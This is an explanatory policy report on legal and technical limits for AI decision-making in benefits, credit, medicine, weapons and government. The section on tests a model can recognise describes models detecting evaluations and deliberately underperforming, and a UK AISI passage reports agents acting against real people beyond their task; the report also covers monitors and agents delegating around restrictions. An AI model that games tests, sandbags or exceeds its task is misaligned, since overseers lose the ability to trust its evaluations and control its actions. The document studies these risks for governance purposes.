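The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

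A German court found that banks almost always refuse a loan when a credit agency gives the applicant a low score. The Court of Justice of the EU therefore ruled that producing the score is itself a decision if the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. Otherwise, companies could escape Article 22 of the GDPR by having one company produce the score and another act on it. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain the score because it had not seen how it was calculated. The EU court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

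The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office. If officers stop a payment nearly every time the AI agent recommends it, the recommendation may count as the decision, even though an officer signs each letter. SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, so a court would have to extend the ruling to cover a single office. Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling broadly enough to allow this. On their reading, it applies if the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even if the person responsible had real power to decide otherwise.

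The judges set no percentage at which reliance becomes decisive. As with Catalonia's prisoner ratings, a high rate of agreement would not by itself show that reliance was decisive.

### Proposals to loosen Article 22, and the UK's new rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that an early compromise draft dropped the change, which suggests that member states shared the concern. National governments agreed their position on the wider data reform on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the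 EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament must also agree before the reform becomes law, so Article 22 still applies unchanged.

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and then loosened its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The British rules cover the same kinds of decision, but for most of them an organisation no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can let a machine decide if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment, have a human intervene and contest the result. Something close to the old prohibition remains for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

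The Act applies when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", so having a person approve it without real review does not exempt it from the rules. However, ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, enforces the rules and can fine organisations up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

The main difference for a benefits claimant is that the EU's rule requires the office to find a legal basis before it automates the decision, while the British rule requires the claimant to object afterwards. Few people who received debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme managed to object. An office could also respect the right to human intervention in form only, by having a reviewer rerun the case through the same system and confirm the result.

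### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and their supervision rather than individual decisions. It lets a high-risk system decide cases by itself, as long as people can oversee it effectively. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits, scoring credit, selecting students and assisting judges.

The duties apply once a system counts as high-risk, but a supplier can exempt a system with a listed use if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. No regulator has to approve this beforehand. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make such a "supporting" system decisive in practice. Suppliers cannot exempt systems that profile individuals, which would include many benefits agents.

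Article 14 is addressed to suppliers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which carries the amended text, they must build a high-risk system so that its overseers can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

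The law requires a person's agreement before each action in only one case. Nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric system, such as one that recognises faces in a crowd, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, tell people when it helps to make decisions about them, and suspend it if they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. A public authority may not use a system that is missing from the EU's register.

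National market surveillance authorities, which also police product safety, will enforce both articles. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for the listed uses on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days before that date, postponed them.

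| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as benefits, credit or policing | 2 December 2027 |
| New system in a regulated product, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Older system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or sooner if its design changes significantly |
| Other older system | Only if its design changes significantly |

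"Older" means the system was on the market or in use before the duties that apply to it began. A benefits office that installs an agent in November 2027 could run it for another 32 months before having to comply. It could also buy the same agent in 2029, because later copies of an unchanged model share the extension. This gives suppliers a reason to sell early and avoid redesigning their products, although AI models change so often that few suppliers may be able to leave theirs unchanged.

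### Being aware of bias and resisting it

The AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that suppliers may treat this as a duty to give notice, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. An officer can read and believe that paragraph and still approve a wrong answer.

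The clause also puts the duty on the party with less control over the problem. A supplier can design the screen and write the instructions, but the office that uses the system decides each officer's caseload, shift length and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read as giving the office a matching duty, although its text does not mention automation bias.

Enforcement would be difficult even then. Careful officers also make mistakes, so one wrong approval does not prove bias. A regulator would need a series of decisions or an expert's opinion on working conditions. Time stamps could help, for instance by showing that an officer approved sixty cases in an hour. The regulator would also have to know the right answer in each case, and people can disagree about the answer, for example about whether a claimant's lodger is really a partner.

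*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also argues that the usual compliance checks, such as checklists, do not easily show whether oversight is effective. Many organisations do not yet use even a checklist. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked who oversees their system tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough.

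On a stricter reading of the law, suppliers must take measures that actually reduce bias. Laux and Ruschemeier reach this conclusion because Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". The best evidence would come from testing each oversight arrangement, as researchers have done with teachers and programmers, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators will demand something so expensive. They propose instead that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. They also warn that measures against bias can go too far, because overseers who learn to distrust a system may reject correct answers and harm the people concerned.

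The July 2026 amendment weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still be competent.

An office that meets both articles may still break the GDPR. Even if its officers are trained and fully warned, a decision could count as automated under the SCHUFA ruling if they let the agent's recommendation determine the outcome.

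### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, the main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

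The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and engage targets without further intervention once activated. Nor does it require a person to approve each target. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and against what to activate the weapon. The United States therefore prefers this wording to "meaningful human control", which many other countries favour in international talks. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon gave an assurance that it did not want weapons operating without human involvement, but that is compatible with a weapon that picks its own targets.

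The directive does not quantify the "appropriate" level of judgment, which depends on the situation. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so its captain can reasonably switch on a defence system that automatically fires at anything approaching fast enough. A drone that searches a town for an hour for vehicles resembling military trucks needs much more judgment from whoever launches it, because it will also encounter buses and ambulances.

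Its firmest requirement is that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that realistic tests support the design and that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended, or will stop or get further instructions if it cannot. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

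The department enforces the directive on itself. Compliance would be merely formal if a weapon passed every review but its commander, when activating it, could not predict what it would hit. Self-enforcement appears to have limits. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog on military AI projects, some of which involve recognising targets. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines are separate from the directive, but the department also enforces them on itself.

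The definitions are also in dispute. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that they need an update because the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. A weapon that falls outside the definition may not need a review.

Because the directive is department policy and not a statute, a secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Some legislators want to change that. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Arms Control Association reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*,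 2026). The rules were not yet law in October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

A statute would stop a secretary from dropping the requirement on their own, and Congress could add reporting duties. But a statute that only repeated the word "appropriate" would not make the standard clearer.

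### Human control of nuclear weapons

The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 states a US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

This policy is more specific than Directive 3000.09. It applies to one kind of weapon and identifies a step that people must perform, whereas the directive lets the degree of human involvement vary. Because people must carry out the order as well as give it, someone could still refuse, as officers did in Seoul.

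It is weaker in other respects. As a statement of policy, it creates no offence and gives nobody a right to sue, so Congress would have to enforce it through hearings and budgets. It also allows AI to do work that precedes the decision, such as detecting an attack or planning a response. A president might have about ten minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If an AI system had identified the attack, ranked the options and recommended one, people could perform every required action while contributing little judgment.

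### Three designs compared

These laws use three basic designs, often in combination. A ban on delegation requires a person to make the decision, as Article 22 does by default. A right to human review, the core of the British rules, lets a machine decide but allows the person affected to ask a human to reconsider. A duty of oversight, as in the AI Act, requires someone to supervise the system, but not necessarily to check each case.

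If an AI benefits agent mistakes a claimant's lodger for an undeclared partner, a ban on automated decisions means an officer has to decide before the payment stops. An officer who does the job properly asks about the living arrangements, sees the lease and keeps the payment going.

If the law gives a claimant only a right to review, her payment stops before a person reviews the case. She gets a letter saying that a machine made the decision and that she can ask for a person to review it. She gets her money back if she understands the letter, replies and reaches a reviewer who looks at the lease, but she may have to live without income in the meantime.

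A duty of oversight does not guarantee that anyone will look at a particular person's case. An overseer checks a sample of decisions and watches the totals. If she notices a sudden rise in cases of undeclared partners, she can suspend the agent and have the office recheck all of them, including those of people who never complained.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The agent proposes to stop 4,000 payments a year, and 200 of these proposals are wrong. Officers need half an hour to examine a case, and they catch three-quarters of the errors in the cases they examine. One in five people whose payments are wrongly stopped asks for a review, as do 160 people whose payments the agent was right to stop. The overseer samples one case in ten.

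| Design | Cases a person examines | Officer hours | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on delegation | 4,000 | 2,000 | 150 | 50 |
| Right to human review | 200 | 100 | 30 | 170 |
| Duty of oversight | 400 | 200 | 15 | 185 |

The ban corrects far more errors, but its advantage depends on officers taking the full half hour. If they rush and catch only a fifth of the errors, the ban corrects 40, barely more than the right to review does.

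The duty of oversight looks worst because the table treats each error as separate. Suppose 120 of the 200 come from the same confusion between lodgers and partners. The overseer's sample would include about 12 of these, and she would spot about 9, probably enough to reveal the pattern. If the office then rechecked every such case with the same care, it would correct about 90 of the 120, which brings the total to 96 with the 6 other errors she finds in her sample.

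A right to review works best when the claimant knows something the office does not, such as who sleeps in which room. It works badly for people who are ill, frightened or unable to understand the office's letter. The law could protect them better by requiring the office to keep paying until the review is over, though some payments would then go to people who are not entitled to them. A later review cannot undo the harm from a nuclear launch or any other use of lethal force, so a person has to decide beforehand.

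A legislature can choose different designs for different decisions within a role. It could let the agent approve claims by itself, under supervision, but require an officer to decide before any payment stops. A wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas the government may be able to recover money it paid by mistake.

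## Limits on what an AI system may do in a role

A law might let an AI agent approve benefit claims but allow only an officer to stop payments. Engineers can implement this by instructing the agent not to stop payments, or by connecting it to the payment system through an account that lacks permission to stop them. Unlike the instruction, the restricted account does not depend on the agent's compliance, so it works even if the agent misreads its instructions or pursues a goal nobody intended.

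### Permitted actions

The strictest design lists what the system may do and blocks everything else. Nolla Health's app, which began prescribing acne treatments in a state-approved pilot in Utah in October 2026, works this way. It can choose only from preapproved treatments, based on facial images and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It accepts only adults, offers no oral medicines and does not cover severe acne. Its likely mistakes are therefore prescribing the wrong cream or mistaking a condition that needs a doctor for acne.

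A list of forbidden actions is weaker, because designers have to foresee every harmful action. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, gave AI agents internet access to test their hacking ability. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people outside the task. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests and resumed most testing only after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs in real time.

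Agents can also get around a restriction by passing work to each other. A benefits agent that is not allowed to stop a payment might ask the fraud unit's agent to do it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, warns that in a long chain of agents each may carry out any request that breaks no fixed rule, so a misunderstanding at the start spreads unchallenged. It recommends that agents question an ambiguous request or ask for a human check even when no rule forbids the request. A firmer safeguard is to apply an agent's limits to any task it passes on, so that the fraud unit's agent could not stop the payment on the benefits agent's behalf.

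### Caps on size and irreversibility

A permitted action can still do great harm if it is large or the system repeats it many times. An agent that is not allowed to stop a claimant's payment could still reduce it to €1, so the office might require an officer's approval for any cut of more than €20 a month. But a faulty rule could lead the agent to make a €20 cut for 40,000 claimants, who would together lose €800,000 a month. The office therefore also needs a daily cap on the number of cuts. If the agent had to wait for an officer after 50 cuts, the fault would affect 50 people on the first day.

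Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter limits on actions that nobody can undo, such as executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email. Drafting an email is reversible, so it needs less control. A delay can make some actions reversible, for instance if the office holds each letter for three days before posting it. However, an action that the office can reverse may still harm the claimant permanently. If she loses her home because a missing benefit left her unable to pay the rent, repaying the benefit later will not restore the home.

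Securities trading has used automated systems for longer than most fields, and one of its best-known failures involved a cap that was written down but not enforced. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a large American stock trader, installed new software on seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, the software's first day of trading, incoming orders triggered obsolete code on the eighth server, which sent millions of unwanted orders into the market in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

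The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that the account collecting these trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any automatic control. The firm built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, so at the average rate a working limit would have stopped the trading in about a second. Nobody acted on 97 emails mentioning the error that Knight's systems had sent staff before the market opened. When engineers tried to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began to malfunction too.

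The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market and block any that exceed preset financial limits or look like mistakes. Knight paid $12 million in the first case brought under the rule. Software outside an AI agent also has to enforce the agent's cap, because Knight would have lost $100 million in the ten minutes a person might take to react.

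### Approval and logs

When an agent reaches a cap, somebody has to decide whether it may continue. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of "span of control", the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively. They argue that an organisation needs to work out how many agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. An expert can oversee fewer agents when the work is complex or critical, so oversight costs more and a human worker may be cheaper than an agent.

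A draft bill that Utah officials published in November 2026 defines clinicians' approval of medical AI output more precisely than most rules do. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a licensed clinician must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Checking a sample, checking afterwards or confirming that a form is complete does not count. The draft also excludes arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it. Reviews by clinicians who have too many cases, too little time or too little information don't count either, a standard that a benefits officer with 63 seconds for each signature would also fail.

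Logs let an outsider find out later what happened. A useful record shows who gave the instruction, which documents the agent read, which version of the model and rules it used, what it did, who approved the action and how long they took. The organisation under investigation should not be able to rewrite this record. One safeguard is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Someone outside the organisation must also keep a recent fingerprint, because otherwise the organisation could alter an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it.

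Few people will read millions of log entries, so deciding what prompts a closer look matters as much as keeping the log. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish continuous, periodic and event-triggered monitoring. A benefits office could combine them by having software scan every decision, an officer read a sample each week, and a senior officer investigate whenever refusals double in a day.

### Authority that expires

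Nolla's permission to prescribe ends automatically after twelve months under Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers only the services in the company's proposal. All parties must sign any change to that proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the app's outputs. The AI office cannot approve a pilot unless the agency that regulates the industry agrees, according to Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

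If an AI system's authority has an expiry date, the operator must make a case for continuing, whereas otherwise critics must show that the system is harmful enough to withdraw. This works only if the authority can be allowed to lapse. Acne patients could go back to waiting for a dermatologist, but a benefits office that has laid off its officers would have to renew its agent's authority whatever the evidence showed. The office should therefore keep enough trained staff to be able to refuse renewal, at least until the first renewal date.

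An AI system should also lose its authority when the evidence for granting it no longer applies. If the supplier replaces the model, the earlier results are from a system no longer in use. Starting again from the first stage after every small update would be expensive, so an office could rerun a fixed set of old cases and restore full review only if the answers changed.

### Stopping the system without stopping the service

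People should keep receiving their benefits when an office switches off its benefits agent. The office can decide in advance that existing payments will continue at their last confirmed amount, that officers will handle urgent new claims, and that other changes will wait. It can also stop the agent in stages, first removing its power to act but still letting it make proposals. The plan requires officers who can still do the work, and a practice floor is meant to ensure that they can.

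A brief stop can help, as events in the stock market have shown. On 6 May 2010 an investment company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to a major index of American shares. According to the official report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, its users had set the program to sell at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. Other programs were rapidly passing the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell to nearly 1,000 points below the previous day's close, a drop of about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within the hour.

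An automatic control halted trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise. Regulators later introduced price bands for individual shares, with a five-minute pause if trading stays stuck at the edge of a band. They also revised the market-wide halts, which now stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, for another 15 minutes if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

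Pauses can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, American markets had nearly 1,300 pauses in individual securities. Many involved funds that hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when they could not trade some of its shares. Trading can wait 15 minutes with little harm, but an automatic halt is a poor model for services that cannot safely stop, such as hospitals and power grids.

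Whoever orders a shutdown must have power over every system involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share.

| Governance | Who can act | For a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation, over the whole system | The office can switch off all the agents that process a claim |
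| Federated: several organisations share a platform and agreed rules | Each organisation over its own agents, with shared rules for the rest | The tax office's agent supplies incomes, so the two offices must agree beforehand who may suspend the link |
| Open: agents meet on public infrastructure | No central authority | The office cannot stop claimants' own agents, but can limit what it accepts from them |

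The 2010 crash happened in a setting similar to the federated one. No trading firm could have stopped the others' programs, but an exchange could pause them all. A government that lets its departments' agents deal with each other may need a body that, like the exchange, can halt traffic between the agents when a fault starts to spread.

### Staged autonomy in Utah's acne pilot

Staged autonomy means loosening oversight step by step as evidence of good performance accumulates. Published accounts describe the three stages of Nolla's pilot differently. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description.

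| Stage | The company's description, in ABC News | ASCO AI in Oncology's description |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it | One physician approves each prescription beforehand |
| Up to 500 patients | The app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | The same, with daily reviews |
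| Remainder of the year | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | A physician reviews a sample each week |

According to the company, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To advance, the app must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

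The app could have a perfect record in the first stage and still make errors later. If it makes an error in a share *p* of cases, the chance that 100 cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%. So at 95% confidence, the true error rate could be as high as about 3% after 100 cases without an error, or about 0.6% after 500. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this upper limit.

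Samples are also slow to reveal a problem. Suppose a physician checks 50 prescriptions a week and 1% of the app's decisions are wrong. The physician's chance of catching at least one error in the first week is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. After six weeks and 300 prescriptions, the chance rises to about 95%. If those 300 were a tenth of all prescriptions, the app would by then have issued about 30 wrong ones.

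These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only half, a clean record in 100 cases is compatible with an error rate of about 6%, and the chance that the weekly sample reveals a problem falls from 39% to 22%. The calculations also assume that errors occur independently, that later patients resemble earlier ones, and that the app does not change. The app can also have a low average error rate and still work badly for one group. If five of the first 100 patients have an unusual skin type and the app treats all five correctly, its error rate for that group could still be as high as 45%.

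An app that physicians would disagree with 10% of the time in the long run would still have about a 6% chance of meeting the company's target of 95% agreement over 100 cases. Disagreement does not always mean the app is wrong, because two competent doctors may choose different creams. If the two physicians in the first stage chose treatments before seeing the app's choice, the state could learn how often doctors disagree with each other, which would make the 95% figure easier to interpret. Avoiding serious adverse events is a weak test with only 100 patients, because if one patient in 1,000 had such an event, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none.

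The short list of treatments therefore protects patients more than the reviews do. Utah's earlier pilot with another company, Doctronic, lacks that advantage because its AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If patients were spread evenly across the drugs, the first group would include just over one patient per drug.

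In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that the state had gone ahead without consulting it. The board warned that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A physician who checks only whether each renewal matches the last prescription can easily miss that kind of harm. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was approving every renewal and that the pilot would advance only after showing consistent safety.

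Under Utah's draft bill, medical AI that acts before a clinician's review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Whoever controls such a system could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, and the state could not waive that liability. Federal law is a separate obstacle. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can relax only their own rules, and that Nolla's app might be a medical device that needs federal review.

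### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers also test models before anyone uses them, which is cheaper and safer than learning from patients. But a test predicts later behaviour only if the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which advanced models detected that they were being tested, and others in which models deliberately performed worse on tests than they could.

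An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. A model takes a forbidden action in 10% of real cases. It recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but behaves as usual in the rest, so it misbehaves in only 1% of tests overall. It has a 37% chance of getting through 100 tests without a fault. If it does, the formula for a clean record would put its error rate below 3%, when the true rate is 10%. More tests would not remove the distortion. A thousand would almost certainly expose some misbehaviour, but would suggest a rate of about 1%.

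Monitoring a model in use can make up for some of this weakness. Developers often have a second AI model read an agent's actions, and the reasoning it writes while planning them, to block harmful actions in time. This method is also becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated.

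Staged autonomy has an advantage here because its cases are real. If supervised and unsupervised cases both come from ordinary patients, the model has fewer clues for telling them apart. To keep this advantage, operators should make sure that the model's instructions and records don't reveal which stage it is in. They should rely most on limits that work whatever goals the model has. An app that can prescribe only mild creams can do little to pursue a hidden goal, whereas an agent with broad access to a government's systems could do much more.

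### Limits on state power

Caps, approvals and logs do not restrain an owner who can remove them, as a head of government may be able to do. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* raises this concern about the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and adds that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the military. It proposes that legislatures set limits on AI in what it considers the most sensitive government work: the military, intelligence and surveillance, and punitive law enforcement.

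One proposal, law-following AI, is to train government systems to obey the law and not just their instructions. Forethought lists unresolved questions about which laws should count, how a system should judge whether an action would probably break them, and where the requirement should apply. Robodebt shows why it is hard to judge whether an action is legal. To refuse an instruction to average people's incomes, a law-following system would have had to reject the government's view of the law. If it had deferred to official legal advice, officials could have directed it by changing that advice. Forethought's more modest alternative is to forbid systems only from helping to undermine the constitutional order, though it concedes that this is also difficult to assess.

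Requiring several people to approve an order avoids relying on the AI's legal judgement, but can slow a lawful response. Suppose each approver has a 20% chance of accepting an unlawful order and, during an emergency, a 95% chance of being reached in time to approve a lawful one. Suppose also that the approvers act independently, and that anyone plotting to issue an unlawful order waits until all of them are available.

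| Rule | Unlawful orders approved | Lawful emergency orders approved in time |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 20% | 95% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 99.3% |
| All three | 0.8% | 85.7% |

Requiring approval from any two of three approvers gives more protection than relying on a single approver and blocks fewer lawful emergency orders. Requiring all three gives far more protection but blocks one lawful emergency order in seven. None of these rules works if the leader can choose the approvers.

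Forethought also suggests limiting the autonomous force that any one person can command. In Davidson's example, a coup could succeed with a tenth of the military's systems. If an army has 10,000 armed drones and nobody can command more than 200, a plotter would need at least five commanders to control that tenth. But the army would have to apply the same limit to engineers, since anyone who can send new software to all 10,000 drones effectively commands them. Geofencing, which prevents weapons from operating in certain areas, could protect the country's own cities. An army would want to lift that restriction if the country were invaded, so lifting it should also require approval from several people.

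Logs could help legislatures and courts supervise government work that they now rarely see. AI companies often cannot monitor this work for them because, according to Forethought, government contracts frequently forbid suppliers to retain data. Forethought recommends comprehensive logs of government AI use with the legal status of federal records, which would make destroying them harder to excuse. Software could automatically report suspicious activity to congressional committees or to a court like the one that reviews secret surveillance requests in the United States. Forethought also recommends letting national security whistleblowers take their concerns to Congress and strengthening the ability of Congress's auditors to inspect secret systems.

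A report to a committee is useful against abuses that take months, such as using AI to search for grounds to prosecute opponents. It would probably come too late to stop a coup, since in Seoul only 82 minutes passed between the helicopters' arrival and the lawmakers' vote. To guard against the use of force, a country would have to depend on limits that apply before an order takes effect, such as caps and joint approval.

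## When the benefits of delegation outweigh the risks

Limits on AI systems have drawbacks. If a doctor has to approve every prescription an AI writes, patients wait longer, and if the AI prescribes better than the doctor, the doctor's changes may make some prescriptions worse. Whether a limit is justified depends on how much good the AI would do without it and how bad the AI's failures would be.

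### Diagnosis in simulated cases

Medicine provides some of the best evidence that AI can outperform professionals. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% of such cases with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

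Microsoft's MAI-DxO starts with a few sentences about a patient, then requests more information and tests until it commits to a diagnosis. Most medical AI instead receives all the symptoms and test results at once, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the MAI-DxO study, describes the method. One AI model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the physician or system requests it. Inside MAI-DxO, another model simulates a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis while another objects to wasteful tests.

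In one case, a hospital patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. A model working without the panel suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The simulation leaves out much of a doctor's work. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or arrive unconscious. In the simulation, a model with the case file answers any specific question about the patient's history or test results, and it generated plausible results for tests missing from the published case. All of the journal's patients were ill, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. The physicians worked alone and could not consult a specialist. The study also stopped at the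 diagnosis, so it does not show whether patients would recover faster.

*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticised the earlier version for denying physicians the books and colleagues they normally rely on. The 2026 results partly address this. References raised the physicians' score on the hard cases by 14 points, but the system was still 47 points ahead.

There is also some evidence from real patients. In a separate study published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center found that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, some based on real emergency cases (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), a summary for clinicians,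 still advises using such models only for second opinions until researchers have tested them on patients as they arrive. Microsoft plans a study of that kind at Beth Israel but has not given a start date.

The case for delegation is stronger where patients would otherwise have no doctor. Nori and colleagues expect much of the benefit to come in remote and poorly funded places, where a system that is right 80% of the time may replace a wait of several months.

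### Debt judgments in Los Angeles

Human decisions in public administration can be poor too. When someone sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can issue a default judgment, and the creditor wins without a hearing. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases, so the court's checks are often their only protection. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check a file, which averages 55 pages, against more than a dozen legal requirements.

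*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for the creditor. The court should have refused 4% of them outright, for example because the creditor had sued too late. In another 10%, the amount was too high, and about a third contained errors that the creditor should have been required to correct before the ruling. The court receives up to 30,000 requests for default judgments a year, so it may wrongly grant more than a thousand of them.

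The researchers built an AI assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those using it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. It helped most where students had to search many documents, reducing errors by up to 62%. Changing defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender did not meaningfully change the assistant's accuracy.

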